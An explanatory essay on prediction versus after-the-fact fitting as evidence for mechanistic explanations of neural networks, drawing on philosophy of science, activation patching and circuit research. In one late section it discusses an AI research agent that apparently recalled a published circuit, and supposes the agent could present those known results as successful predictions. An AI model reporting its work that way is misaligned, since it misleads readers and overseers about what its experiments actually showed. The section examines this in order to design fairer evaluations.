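# Prediction and after-the-fact fitting as evidence for mechanistic explanations of neural networks

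## Mechanistic explanations and the two ways evidence can fit them

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network describes which internal parts of the network produce a behavior, and by what steps. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability may form a hypothesis and then discover that it also fits behavior they never used in building it, or they may start from a puzzling behavior and look for parts that would account for it. Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century over whether evidence counts for more when a theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it. The view that it does is called predictivism.

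Suppose two researchers, Ines and Omar, study the same small language model. Ines has watched the model only on ordinary English prose. From this she writes down the hypothesis that one attention head (a component that copies information from one position in the text to another) tags each word with the word before it, and that another head in a later layer uses those tags to find the current word's previous appearance and copy whatever followed it. If she is right, the model should be able to continue a string of random words once the string starts to repeat, even though ordinary prose contains no such strings. She writes down this prediction before testing it, and the model continues the string almost perfectly.

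Omar works elsewhere and has never seen Ines's notes. He stumbles on the random-string behavior and cannot see how a model trained on prose can do it. He examines the heads one by one until he has an account that would explain it. In his account, the same two heads have the same roles as in Ines's.

Suppose a reviewer is deciding whether to rely on this hypothesis and learns whose notebook it came from. Should she trust it more if it came from Ines? One reason to do so is that Ines's hypothesis could have failed, while Omar would have kept adjusting his until something fitted. A reason not to is that the order in which each of them noticed things doesn't affect whether the two heads do what the hypothesis describes.

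### What a circuit hypothesis claims

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. It computes these scores through layers of smaller components. Attention heads move information between positions in the sequence, and blocks of simple units called neurons transform the information at each position. Training sets the model's weights, a large collection of numbers that stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers that the components compute on a particular input, so they vary with the text. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide reverse engineering such a system into decomposing it into parts, describing what each part does, and checking whether the descriptions are correct.

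A circuit is a set of connected components that, on some researcher's hypothesis, carries out one identifiable computation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a made-up example small enough to hold in the head. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". One neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize". Everything else is irrelevant to this completion. That last clause is easy to overlook, but it is part of the claim: whoever proposes a circuit asserts that certain parts do certain jobs in a certain arrangement, and also that the rest of the network could do something different without spoiling the behavior. (Real circuits are much messier, as Heimersheim and Nanda are quick to add.)

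*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities whose organization produces a phenomenon, a definition borrowed from the philosophy of biology and neuroscience. An account of a mechanism implies what should happen when someone intervenes on it. If the neuron raises the score of "Prize", disabling it should lower that score, which anyone with a copy of the model can test.

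### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means disabling a component and seeing what changes in the output. The experimenter replaces the component's activations with zeros or with their average over some dataset. The average is a little more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network.

Ablation does not separate the different kinds of information a component may carry, though. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and we want to know where it stores the connection between landmark and city. Its activations on that prompt encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a location. Zeroing a component can ruin the answer by destroying any of this information. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, lets the experimenter choose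 which kind to test. In the procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, she runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one component's activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the scores shift from "Rome" toward "Paris". She repeats this for every component of interest. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift points to components that deal with the landmark. Copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would trace the language of the prompt instead.

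The direction of copying affects which components an experiment identifies. The clean prompt produces the behavior, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. In the "Nobel Peace" example, corrupting parts of the clean run identifies the attention head, the neuron and the two input words, because damage to any of them breaks the completion. Restoring parts of the corrupted run one at a time identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head doesn't restore the completion while "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who ran only the restoring experiment might therefore report a circuit with one part.

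Redundancy can instead make a component look less important than it is. Some models contain backup heads, which contribute little until an experimenter disables the main head and then replace much of its contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution, so an important head looked roughly a third as important as it was.

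Experimenters make other choices besides direction. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six involved in testing a circuit by ablation, including how finely to divide the network, what to put in place of the removed activations, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what causes the network's output. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied the measure of success and the method of corruption in several settings and found that these choices could lead to quite different interpretations. To evaluate a claim that patching supports a circuit, readers therefore need to know which patching experiment the researcher ran and whether they chose it before or after seeing the result.

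Inputs are in-distribution if they resemble those a network was trained or studied on, and out-of-distribution if they differ from them systematically. Ines studied the model on prose, so the random strings are out-of-distribution for her hypothesis, which is much of why her success is striking. Patching results alone don't support conclusions about behavior beyond the family of prompts in the experiment, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress. An intervention can also push the network's *internal* activity into states that no normal input would cause. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) cautions that breaking a behavior in that way is uninteresting as evidence about the circuit, since such a disruption can break the behavior however the circuit works.

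According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a good case for a circuit shows that patching restores the behavior, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples that the researcher held back. None of these results shows by itself whether it was predicted or accommodated. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which sweeps through components to generate a hypothesis, from confirmatory patching, which tests an existing hypothesis, typically by corrupting everything outside the proposed circuit at once. Ablation can likewise generate a hypothesis or test one. If Omar found his two heads because ablating them stopped the random-string behavior, he cannot present the same ablation as a successful prediction.

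### Prediction, accommodation and predictivism

The philosopher Roger White drew the distinction in 2003 in terms of design. On his account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a theorist who selects a theory that entails some datum has accommodated the datum if she designed the theory to entail it, and predicted it if she did not. "Entails" is too strict for circuits, because a circuit hypothesis usually implies only that the model will behave in a certain way on most prompts, to some degree. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) replaces "entails" with "fits", which suits circuits better. In this looser sense, a hypothesis accommodates evidence if it fits the evidence because someone built it to, and predicts the evidence if it fits without anyone having built it to.

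These definitions depend on whether the evidence was used to form the hypothesis, not on when it became known. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, by contrast defined predictivism by timing, as the view that evidence confirms a theory less if it was already known when the theory was proposed. On White's definition, Ines would have predicted the random-string behavior even if a colleague had published it the year before, provided it played no part in her reasoning. Since she also stated the result before anyone knew it, her prediction was a forecast as well. The labels apply to a hypothesis paired with a piece of evidence, never to a hypothesis alone. Omar accommodated the random-string behavior, but if he then tests his two heads on computer code and they behave as his account implies, he will have predicted that result.

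Dellsén uses the term "naive predictivism" for the most extreme view of prediction's advantage, on which accommodated evidence gives no support at all. This view has a consequence that is hard to accept. Suppose Ines's circuit correctly predicts ten ablation results, and an eleventh reveals a backup head, which she adds to the circuit. Because she built the amended circuit to fit all eleven results, it has no support on the naive view, while the old circuit, which is clearly worse, keeps the support of the first ten.

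Strong predictivism is more moderate. On this view, accommodated evidence supports a hypothesis, but prediction is better in itself, so the same evidence would always have supported the hypothesis more if it had been predicted, other things being equal. According to weak predictivism, prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as a reliable method of arriving at hypotheses or freedom from overfitting. Philosophers disagree about what this other thing is but agree that the sign can be overridden. Dellsén's example is a hypothesis generated by a random process. Once we know where it came from, we can't infer from its successes that the method behind it was sound, because we already know there was no method.

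The two views have different implications when the reviewer can check Ines's work herself. If Ines's forecast matters only as a sign that she worked carefully, it adds little once the reviewer can go through every step. A strong predictivist would say the reviewer should still give the forecast extra credit. Most philosophers who have written on the question find that mysterious, because it makes the support for a claim about a network depend on facts about Ines.

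White calls his own view strong, but Dellsén counts him among the weak predictivists. Dellsén is right on the definitions just given, because White treats a successful prediction as evidence of something else, namely that the theorist's way of choosing theories was reliably aimed at the truth. By "strong," White means that the advantage of prediction would not entirely disappear for an observer who had all the scientific community's evidence and background knowledge. Whether prediction is valuable in itself is a separate question from whether its value survives full information, and the second is more pressing for anyone who has a complete copy of the network.

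### One hypothesis with two histories, or two hypotheses

So far Ines and Omar have agreed about the mechanism. Suppose Omar's search had instead led him to three heads and a neuron, which account for the random strings just as well as Ines's two heads do. The reviewer would then have to choose between two hypotheses that differ in more than how they were reached. Omar's has more parts and may rest on more data, and one of the two may fit better with what is known about similar models.

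People easily confuse these questions. *The Paradox of Predictivism*, a 2008 philosophical study by Barnes, opens with two financial advisors who each have an account of the last five years of price changes. One offered his account before those years and the other after, and most readers will want to hire the first. But this example compares two advisors, each with his own account. To examine whether the history itself matters, Barnes uses thought experiments that hold the theory fixed, such as a bizarrely irregular curve that someone draws either through existing data points or before any of the points are in. Real cases seldom let us hold the theory fixed. Chemists who believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston gave it negative weight to explain why some things grow heavier when they burn. Nobody can say with confidence how well supported the theory would have been had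 it predicted the weight gain, because it is unclear what that version of the theory would have been.

*Friedman's Prediction vs. Explanation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, compares a theory that has made successful predictions with one built on more data. One participant objects that using two scientists "seems to pointlessly confound the example with extraneous variables". This objection is fair if the aim is to isolate the effect of a theory's history.

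The same goes for the one experiment on how ordinary people judge these cases. Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023), in *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, gave 101 people a story about a patient and two doctors. One doctor diagnosed an invented disease, Ebrosis, and correctly predicted which three of twenty routine tests would come back positive. The other saw the results first and diagnosed a different invented disease, Morinus. Participants rated the predicting doctor as more reliable (p = .003). Their preference for the predicted diagnosis was weaker, significant on one statistical test (p = .019) but not quite on another (p = .068). When they explained their probability judgments in writing, 59 of the 101 expressed no preference, most often because both doctors had the same evidence. The study gives some evidence about how people choose between rival hypotheses, and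 hints that they credit a correct prediction to the doctor more readily than to the diagnosis. It cannot show whether people would trust the same diagnosis differently depending on how a doctor reached it, because neither diagnosis was presented both ways.

Answering one question does not settle the other. Someone who thinks history makes no difference to a fixed hypothesis can still prefer Ines's two heads to Omar's four components because his extra parts look like patches. Someone who gives Ines credit for her forecast can still side with Omar if his hypothesis fits much more data. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, likewise argue that the debate contains several problems that should be separated.

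### Why networks are an unusual subject

Philosophers worked out these positions with examples from the study of planets, light and chemical elements. A researcher has far more access to a neural network than to any of these. She can read every weight, and she can repeat a run with one activation changed, thousands of times in an afternoon. Sharkey and colleagues note that this degree of access and control is impossible in biological systems. Omar can therefore devise a new test of his fitted explanation and have the result within hours. A laboratory could even stage something close to the comparison that Barnes had to imagine, by showing a set of behaviors to one team and hiding it from another, though the two teams might not arrive at the same hypothesis.

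A network's behavior has many possible explanations. GPT-2 small, a language model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 144 attention heads. That makes 2^144 possible sets of heads, or about 2 × 10^43, without counting the different things each head might do. Heads may also be the wrong parts to count. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that individual heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct decomposition at all. Many different algorithms can produce the same outputs, and the network may have learned one that a person wouldn't guess. For example, researchers found that a small model trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face) had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, where a human would simply carry. With so many candidates, a determined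 search will usually find an explanation that fits the behavior that prompted it.

A reviewer can also have complete access to a network without completely understanding it. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, concede that prediction seems to add little for someone with perfect information, but they reject that standpoint because no working scientist ever occupies it. The reviewer with a copy of the network comes closer than most, but she still cannot tell from the weights what the model will do with an input nobody has tried. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network in terms of using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Until the reviewer can make such predictions herself, knowing that Ines once did may tell her something she cannot, in practice, learn from the weights.

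## What makes a prediction novel

On White's definition, Ines predicted the random-string behavior and Omar accommodated it. But White's is only one account of what makes a result new to a hypothesis. Philosophers call this property novelty and have argued over its definition for more than half a century. Most of their definitions classify Ines's case the same way, but they differ on Omar's case and on much of what interpretability researchers report as successful tests.

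### Novelty as timing

A result is temporally novel for a theory if nobody knew it when the theory was constructed. Karl Popper thought a scientific theory should make risky predictions, so he also required that we would have expected the opposite result without the theory. Imre Lakatos judged research programs by whether each new version of their theories led to new facts. His standard was also strict at first, but *On Novel Facts* by Carrier recounts that he later counted old facts in a program's favor if the program explained them in a new way. Elie Zahar objected that almost any fact would then count, because a new theory changes the meaning of its terms and so gives a new explanation of nearly every fact it covers.

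Ines's forecast passes the test of timing. It would have failed if a colleague had already published the result, even if her notebook and the network were exactly the same. The usual historical counterexample to this test is the slow drift of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers knew about the drift long before Einstein explained it, but almost everyone still counts it as evidence for general relativity.

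Dates are at least easy to check, as Douglas and Magnus point out. But temporal novelty is also very easy to produce with neural networks. Nobody knows what a model will do with a string of random words that nobody has typed before. Ines could type ten thousand such strings and get ten thousand temporally novel results, but the reviewer would learn almost nothing from most of them.

### Novelty as independence from construction

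In 1973 Zahar proposed that a fact is novel for a hypothesis if it was not part of the problem the hypothesis was meant to solve. Michael Gardner later noticed that Zahar's examples fitted a different idea. He called Zahar's stated definition problem-novelty and the other idea use-novelty. A result is use-novel for a theory if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, whether or not it was part of the problem.

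A variation on Omar's case shows how problem-novelty and use-novelty differ. Suppose that after finding the random-string behavior by chance, he put it aside and worked out what the two heads do purely by reading the model's weights. The behavior would still be the problem he set out to solve, so it would not be problem-novel. But it would be use-novel, because he would not have fitted anything to it and his account could easily have failed to explain it. Counting the behavior as novel seems better, and most later philosophers have understood novelty as use-novelty.

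Use-novelty has drawn more objections than any other definition. Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes, knowledge and intentions do not seem relevant to how well supported the theory is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists half a dozen philosophers who similarly object that use-novelty makes the assessment of a theory depend on the mental life of whoever constructed it. Alan Musgrave had already framed the problem as one of fairness between people. If two scientists reach the same theory by different routes, as Ines and Omar did, the same evidence could support it when one of them proposes it and not when the other does. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, grants that this looks like a reduction to absurdity.

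In practice, it can also be hard to tell which facts a theorist used. Carrier's example is Lavoisier's oxygen theory, whose origin historians have traced variously to the bubbling of gas out of heated metal compounds, a general theory of the gaseous state, the makeup of acids, and the weight that metals gain on heating. Each history gives a different list of facts that Lavoisier did not use, and therefore of facts that support his theory. Gardner proposed asking only whether the theorist knew the fact, since nobody can build a theory to fit a fact they have never heard of. Carrier replies that we would still have to take the theorist's word for it, and that if two people had the same hypothesis and the same evidence, the more ignorant one would deserve more praise.

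Interpretability researchers can trace which data shaped a hypothesis more easily than historians of chemistry can. Much of the work runs through code, so logs can record which prompts a researcher ran before settling on a hypothesis. Algorithms do some of the searching, and although they have no intentions, we can check whether their input datasets included the random strings. Judging use-novelty requires a record of which data shaped the hypothesis, and a theorist's thoughts are only one, rather poor, source for it. Such records address the complaint that we cannot find out which data were used, but they don't settle Leplin's deeper question of why that should matter.

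### Novelty relative to rival theories

In Musgrave's own proposal, novelty does not depend on the theorist. A result is novel for a theory if the best available rival does not also imply it, either because the rival implies a different result or because it implies nothing either way. Suppose the best rival to the two-head hypothesis is that the model has memorized which words tend to follow which in English. If that were true, the model should fail on random strings. Its behavior on random strings is therefore novel for the two-head hypothesis, whether Ines or Omar proposes it.

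Worrall has two objections to Musgrave's definition. First, if neither of two theories can explain some awkward fact, the supporters of one can add the fact to their theory as an extra clause, and if they do so first, it counts as support for their theory. Second, a theory can lose support merely because a new rival explains the same fact. Newton's theory explains the slow wobble of the Earth's axis, and so does general relativity. On Musgrave's view, the wobble therefore stopped supporting Newton's theory once Einstein had published, though neither the theory nor the wobble had changed. Worrall prefers to say that the wobble supports both theories and doesn't help us choose between them. Applying the definition to circuit research raises a further problem, because there are often no rival explanations. If a published circuit is the first explanation anyone has offered for a behavior, every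 result it implies is novel in Musgrave's sense.

Leplin combined a rival condition with a construction condition. His independence condition requires that someone could reconstruct the reasoning that leads to the theory without citing the result, even in general terms. His uniqueness condition requires that no alternative theory gives a viable reason to expect the result when the theory first explains and predicts it. Critics have asked why the date should matter, since a rival proposed a year later would undermine the argument for the theory just as much. This worry is serious for circuits because GPT-2 small has 2^144 possible sets of attention heads, so the absence of a published rival may show only that nobody has looked for one.

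### Endorsement novelty and functional novelty

Barnes thinks novelty depends on the basis on which someone endorsed a theory, and that it is a mistake to look at how the theory was constructed. A result is endorsement-novel for a person if that person publicly gave the theory a probability high enough to stake some credibility on, and based that probability on evidence that did not include observations of the result.

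Suppose Ines had written down twelve hypotheses, thought each unlikely, and picked the two-head hypothesis only after seeing the random-string result. She built none of the twelve to fit the result, so the result is use-novel for all of them. The result is not endorsement-novel for the one she now believes, because it is her reason for believing it. Barnes's definition works better here, since anyone who makes enough guesses will be right about something. It also allows for degrees, because the more confidently Ines endorsed her hypothesis beforehand, the more strongly she predicted its consequences.

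Swinburne's *Predictivism* (1997), which predates Barnes's proposal, shows the limits of this idea. Swinburne argues that who proposed what, and when, is normally irrelevant unless it suggests that someone has evidence the public lacks. For example, if a card-sharp bets on the order of a pack that a rival has shuffled, we take the bet seriously because the card-sharp may know something we don't. By this reasoning, Ines's confidence should add little for a reviewer who can check her work. A company's staff should get more credit for endorsing an account of a model whose weights outsiders cannot inspect.

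Alai (2013), in *Novel Predictions and the No Miracle Argument*, tries to define novelty without relying on the theorist's biography. On his "functional" account, a result is novel for a theory if it was not essential to building the theory or choosing its auxiliary assumptions, was improbable beforehand, and differs in kind from the data that were essential. Improbability and difference come in degrees, so functional novelty does too.

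On Alai's definition, the random strings are as novel for Omar's hypothesis as for Ines's, because it is the same hypothesis. Omar used the strings to reach the two heads, but Ines's notebook proves that a researcher can reach the same heads from prose alone, so the strings were not essential. The strings also look nothing like prose. And a model with tens of thousands of tokens to choose from would almost never continue a random string correctly by luck, though the result would be much less surprising to someone who had seen other language models do it.

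His conditions are hard to apply without someone like Ines. To know that a result was inessential, we need to know that there is another route to the hypothesis, and usually nobody has taken one. The condition about difference in kind is even harder to apply to networks, because a network may process two prompts with the same components in the same way even if they look unrelated to a person, and may process two prompts differently even if they differ only by a comma.

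### Grading what a circuit hypothesis can predict

Anyone who gives credit for additional facts has to say what counts as one fact. Carrier defines a fact as a regular relation between two measurable quantities when everything else stays the same. His example is Torricelli's hypothesis that we live at the bottom of a sea of air. It explained why suction pumps cannot raise water more than about ten meters, and it implied that heavier liquids rise less far and that a column of liquid stands lower on a mountain. Carrier's definition counts these as three facts. Repeating the mountain experiment on a different mountain tests the third fact again and doesn't add a fourth. Similarly, Ines's ten thousand random strings test the same fact repeatedly.

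This suggests grading a circuit hypothesis's predictions by how much they depart from the situation the researcher originally studied. The least novel predictions concern held-out inputs of the same kind. For example, in the indirect object identification task, GPT-2 small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If a researcher works out a circuit on such sentences and then tests it on others with new names and gifts, only the prompts have changed.

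A prediction about a new intervention can be novel even if the prompts stay the same, because the researcher measures a relation that nobody used in forming the hypothesis. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested such a prediction in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Earlier researchers had sorted the heads of several circuits into groups that supposedly do the same job. If they were right, swapping the weights of two heads in one group should barely change the model's output. Haklay and colleagues made these swaps and scored the published groupings from −1 to 1, where a higher score means that heads are more interchangeable with others in their own group than with heads outside it. The published grouping for the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groupings. Across the five circuits tested this way, the published groupings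 scored between 0.02 and 0.21, always above chance, so the prediction held, although the scores were low in absolute terms.

A label that fits the original task can stop fitting when the inputs are shifted to a different kind of prompt. Earlier work on the same task in another small model, Pythia-160M, had described one head as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues ran that head on 150 passages from a large general text collection, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

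A prediction about a new kind of behavior goes further, because the thing to be explained is also different. For example, Ines's hypothesis implies a characteristic mistake. If a word was followed by one word earlier in the text but should now be followed by another, the two heads will push the model toward the earlier one. Researchers have made real predictions of this type about the errors Claude 3.5 Haiku would make in breaking lines of text. Predictions about the effects of more training go further still, because the weights change too. Ines might predict that training the model on text without repetition would weaken both heads together.

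Predictions about other models keep the least of the original setting. Because Ines's second head needs information that the first one wrote in an earlier layer, a model with only one layer of attention could not work in the way she describes. Details such as the number of heads are less likely to carry over to another model. In the versions that Haklay and colleagues used, the circuit for the Mary-and-John task has 18 heads in six groups in GPT-2 small, and 14 heads in seven groups in Pythia-160M.

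The grades measure how far a prediction is from the original data, not how relevant it is to the hypothesis. A hypothesis about one network has implications for another only if we assume that training tends to produce similar circuits. If Ines's forecast about another model fails, that assumption may be wrong and her account of the first model may still be correct. Predictions about further training also require assumptions about how training changes a network. New interventions and shifted inputs require fewer such assumptions, so a failed prediction about them counts more directly against the circuit. The order of the grades is also rough, since a routine ablation of one more head may be less novel than a cleverly chosen held-out prompt.

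### Two hospitals and the held-out test

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, argue that most of the correct answers machine-learning models give on held-out examples are closer to accommodations, though many researchers would call them predictions. They apply White's definitions, which were written for theories, to trained models. White compared a theorist to someone choosing a theory off a library shelf. Training similarly selects one setting of the weights from all those the architecture allows. A correct output for some input is an accommodation if training selected the model to give that output for that input, and a prediction if it did not.

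They trained an image-recognition network to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using only images from one Dutch hospital. They then tested it on slides they had held back from that hospital and on 34,904 images from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen cancerous image above a randomly chosen healthy one; guessing would give 0.5. The network scored 0.98 on the first hospital's slides and 0.94 on the second hospital's images.

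Pizzochero and Ratti don't count the correct answers from either hospital as pure predictions, even though the model had seen none of the test images, because they think training selects a model on patterns rather than on individual images. A pattern, in the sense they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is a regularity that lets one describe the data more briefly than by listing every pixel. An unseen image from the first hospital contains the same patterns of cancer and staining as the training images. In the ideal case, where it was generated in exactly the same way, they count a correct answer as pure accommodation. An image from the second hospital shares the patterns of cancer but not of staining, so a correct answer is a mixture of accommodation and prediction. A pure prediction would require an input that shares no patterns with the training data, and the model could then be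 correct only by luck.

They also propose a score for where an output falls between these extremes. It measures how far an input lies from its nearest training examples in the network's internal representation, with 0 for a duplicate and 1 for an input unrelated to anything in training. Using the ten nearest examples, the median score on the second hospital's images was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for incorrect ones, so the outputs most like predictions were also the most likely to be wrong. The result was similar for ESM-2, a much larger model that fills in missing parts of protein sequences. Its correct answers had a median score of 0.17 on proteins that entered a public database about five years after its training data ended.

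The score is weaker evidence than the argument about patterns. It barely differs between the two hospitals, although by the criterion one yields only accommodations and the other a mixture. Median scores for correct answers ran from 0.10 to 0.18 on the first hospital's held-back images and from 0.10 to 0.19 on the second's, depending on the number of neighbors. Pizzochero and Ratti take this as a sign that even the second hospital's images are mostly familiar. But a network that had learned to ignore staining, as one would hope, would also represent the two hospitals' images alike, so a low score could reflect either an easy test or a network that has generalized well.

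The argument about patterns also applies to circuit hypotheses, where it supports Carrier's point about mountains. Suppose that in every prompt a researcher uses, the name that appears only once comes first, as "Mary" does in the example above. On one account, a certain head picks out the unrepeated name; on another, it picks out the first name. Both accounts will pass every held-out test of the same form, however many prompts it contains. The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" would immediately distinguish them. A held-out test can show that an explanation isn't fitted to accidents of particular prompts, but not that it isn't fitted to accidents of the *template*. On Pizzochero and Ratti's criterion, an explanation tested only in this way has accommodated everything it has been tested on, even though each individual prompt is use-novel.

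They make an exception for general relativity, which in their view truly predicted the bending of starlight because principles that did not come from the data helped to select the theory. A circuit hypothesis may have similar support if a researcher derived it partly from the weights and from what an attention head can compute. A hypothesis found by sweeping through components until something fits the prompts has much less of this support.

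### When the answer was already published

Haklay and colleagues studied a case that none of these definitions was designed for. They built an AI research agent on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it twenty prompts for a task and a list of the components in a circuit that human researchers had already analyzed. The agent planned and ran its own experiments, including activation patching, and wrote a description of what each component does. A second model, GPT-5, then tried to match these descriptions to the published ones. Across six published analyses, the agent seemed competitive with the human experts.

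The researchers then asked Claude directly what it knew about the Mary-and-John circuit, without letting it run anything. It listed the heads by layer and number and gave the published role of each. This knowledge had not been obvious from its earlier work, because Claude had not mentioned recognizing the task, most of its explanations avoided the published terminology, and its reproduction of the circuit contained mistakes. On a different task, where Claude showed no explicit familiarity with the published findings, it could still guess an algorithm close to the published one.

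The researchers tested whether the agent relied on its experiments by mixing the results with randomly shuffled ones. If the agent was only reciting the published account, corrupted results should have made little difference. Performance held up until about 70% of the mixture was noise and then fell substantially, so the experiments did matter. But this does not show that the agent would have reached the same descriptions without the published account in its training data. It may have recalled candidate descriptions and used the experiments only to choose among them.

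Suppose such an agent proposes the published circuit and cites the circuit's agreement with the published experiments as a success. Those results are not temporally novel, since they were public before the agent existed. They are not problem-novel, because the agent's task was to explain that circuit. They also fail Gardner's test, because the agent knew about them. They may still be use-novel, since the agent could have known the results without using them, but Douglas and Magnus sensibly suggest presuming accommodation when we cannot tell. The results are endorsement-novel only if someone can show that the agent would have been as confident in the circuit without them. Douglas and Magnus describe a scientist who secretly collects data, fits a theory to them, and then announces the same data as a prediction. The agent's report could mislead readers in the same way, even if nobody intended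 it to.

The memorized answer undermines the evidence that the agent can find circuits, but it doesn't affect Musgrave's and Alai's definitions, which concern the hypothesis and not its author. If the published results favored the circuit over its rivals before, they still do. And when the agent invents prompts unlike the original ones, such as a sentence in which a company sends a client a proposal, the results can be a real test of the published circuit, because nobody built the circuit to fit them.

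Informed guessing undermines that evidence for a different reason. An agent that has never seen the published solution hasn't used it, but if the task has only a few plausible solutions, a match was never improbable. Withholding the paper from training would prevent the agent from recalling the answer, but not from guessing it. A fair test would need a circuit that nobody had published when the agent's training data were collected, and a record of the underlying model's guess before the agent runs its first experiment.

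## The case that the order of hypothesis and evidence is irrelevant

The definition of novelty matters only if novel evidence deserves extra weight, and many philosophers deny that it does. The dispute was already heated in the 1840s. Critics of theories about unobservable things, such as light waves, complained that anyone can adjust such a theory until it fits what is already known. William Whewell answered that a theory cannot predict surprising new facts by luck. Giere's *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses* quotes his conclusion that a theory with such successes must be "not a mere formula of observed facts, but a truth of a deeper kind".

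John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and that it was strange for scientific thinkers to give them much weight. He was right about some predictions. Giere imagines a physicist using the wave theory to predict the pattern of light behind a straight edge, in an experiment that had come out the same way many times before. The prediction would have succeeded even if the wave theory were false. Ines could similarly predict that her model will complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" again tomorrow.

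In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) and explained why prediction still looks better than after-the-fact fitting. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some reason for it, and that reason also supports the hypothesis, while someone who fits a hypothesis to the data may have no reason for it except the fit. Ines had watched the model on prose and knew what attention heads can do, so her hypothesis had some support before she tried any random strings. If she had picked her two heads by drawing lots, Keynes would say that her forecast was a lucky guess and that making it before the test added no support.

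### The argument step by step

The argument behind Keynes's position starts from the fact that a hypothesis has a fixed content. The two-head hypothesis makes the same claim about the same two heads in Ines's notebook and in Omar's. What this claim implies about random strings is a matter of logic, or of probability if it only makes a result likely, and neither researcher can change it. How well a result supports the hypothesis then depends on how probable the hypothesis was without the result, and on how strongly it and its rivals lead us to expect the result. Bayes' theorem combines these quantities:

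P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H | E) is the probability of the hypothesis H given the evidence E. The formula has no term for when or why someone proposed H, so neither affects this probability.

Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, adds that we should normally use all the evidence we have, whereas a predictivist seems to reward ignorance. If Omar could have gained more support for the same hypothesis by not looking at the random strings until he had finished, he had a reason to avoid evidence. Researchers do hide test data from themselves, but usually because they don't trust themselves to interpret it fairly, which supports weak but not strong predictivism.

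Maher found a gap in the argument. He agreed that the probability of H given E depends only on H and E, but he pointed out that E need not be all the evidence. The fact that Ines predicted E is a further fact about the world, and it might bear on H. Nothing in Bayes' theorem rules out that

P(H | E, and E was predicted) > P(H | E, and E was accommodated).

Paul Horwich tried to rule this out by asserting that the only relevant information is that the theory fits the data. Maher replied that this claim assumes what Horwich set out to prove. The argument therefore shows that history cannot change how much E itself supports H. To show that history never matters, it would also need the premise that facts about how someone reached H are never evidence about H.

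### One result and eight settings

Colin Howson gave Keynes's explanation a mathematical form. His historical example is the drift in Mercury's orbit, which general relativity implies without adjustment. Newton's theory can also fit the drift if the sun is slightly flattened, but someone has to choose the amount of flattening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* describes how Howson compared the two theories.

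Suppose there are only two frameworks and each starts with a probability of 1/2. The rigid framework implies the result that we observe. The adjustable framework has eight equally likely settings, only one of which implies it, and the other seven imply that it won't happen. Each setting therefore starts at 1/16. The result eliminates seven settings, leaving the rigid framework and the one that fits, whose starting probabilities were 1/2 and 1/16. The odds are 8 to 1 in favor of the rigid framework. Rescaling the two so that they add up to 1 gives the final probabilities:

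| | Before the result | After the result |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid framework | 1/2 | 8/9 |
| Adjustable framework, all settings together | 1/2 | 1/9 |
| The one setting that fits | 1/16 | 1/9 |

This calculation doesn't depend on when anyone proposed either framework. The result multiplies the probabilities of the rigid framework and the fitting setting by the same factor, 16/9. The rigid framework ends up more probable because the fitting setting, being a more specific claim, started out less probable. If we measure support by the increase in probability, as Howson did, the rigid framework gains eight times as much as the fitting setting.

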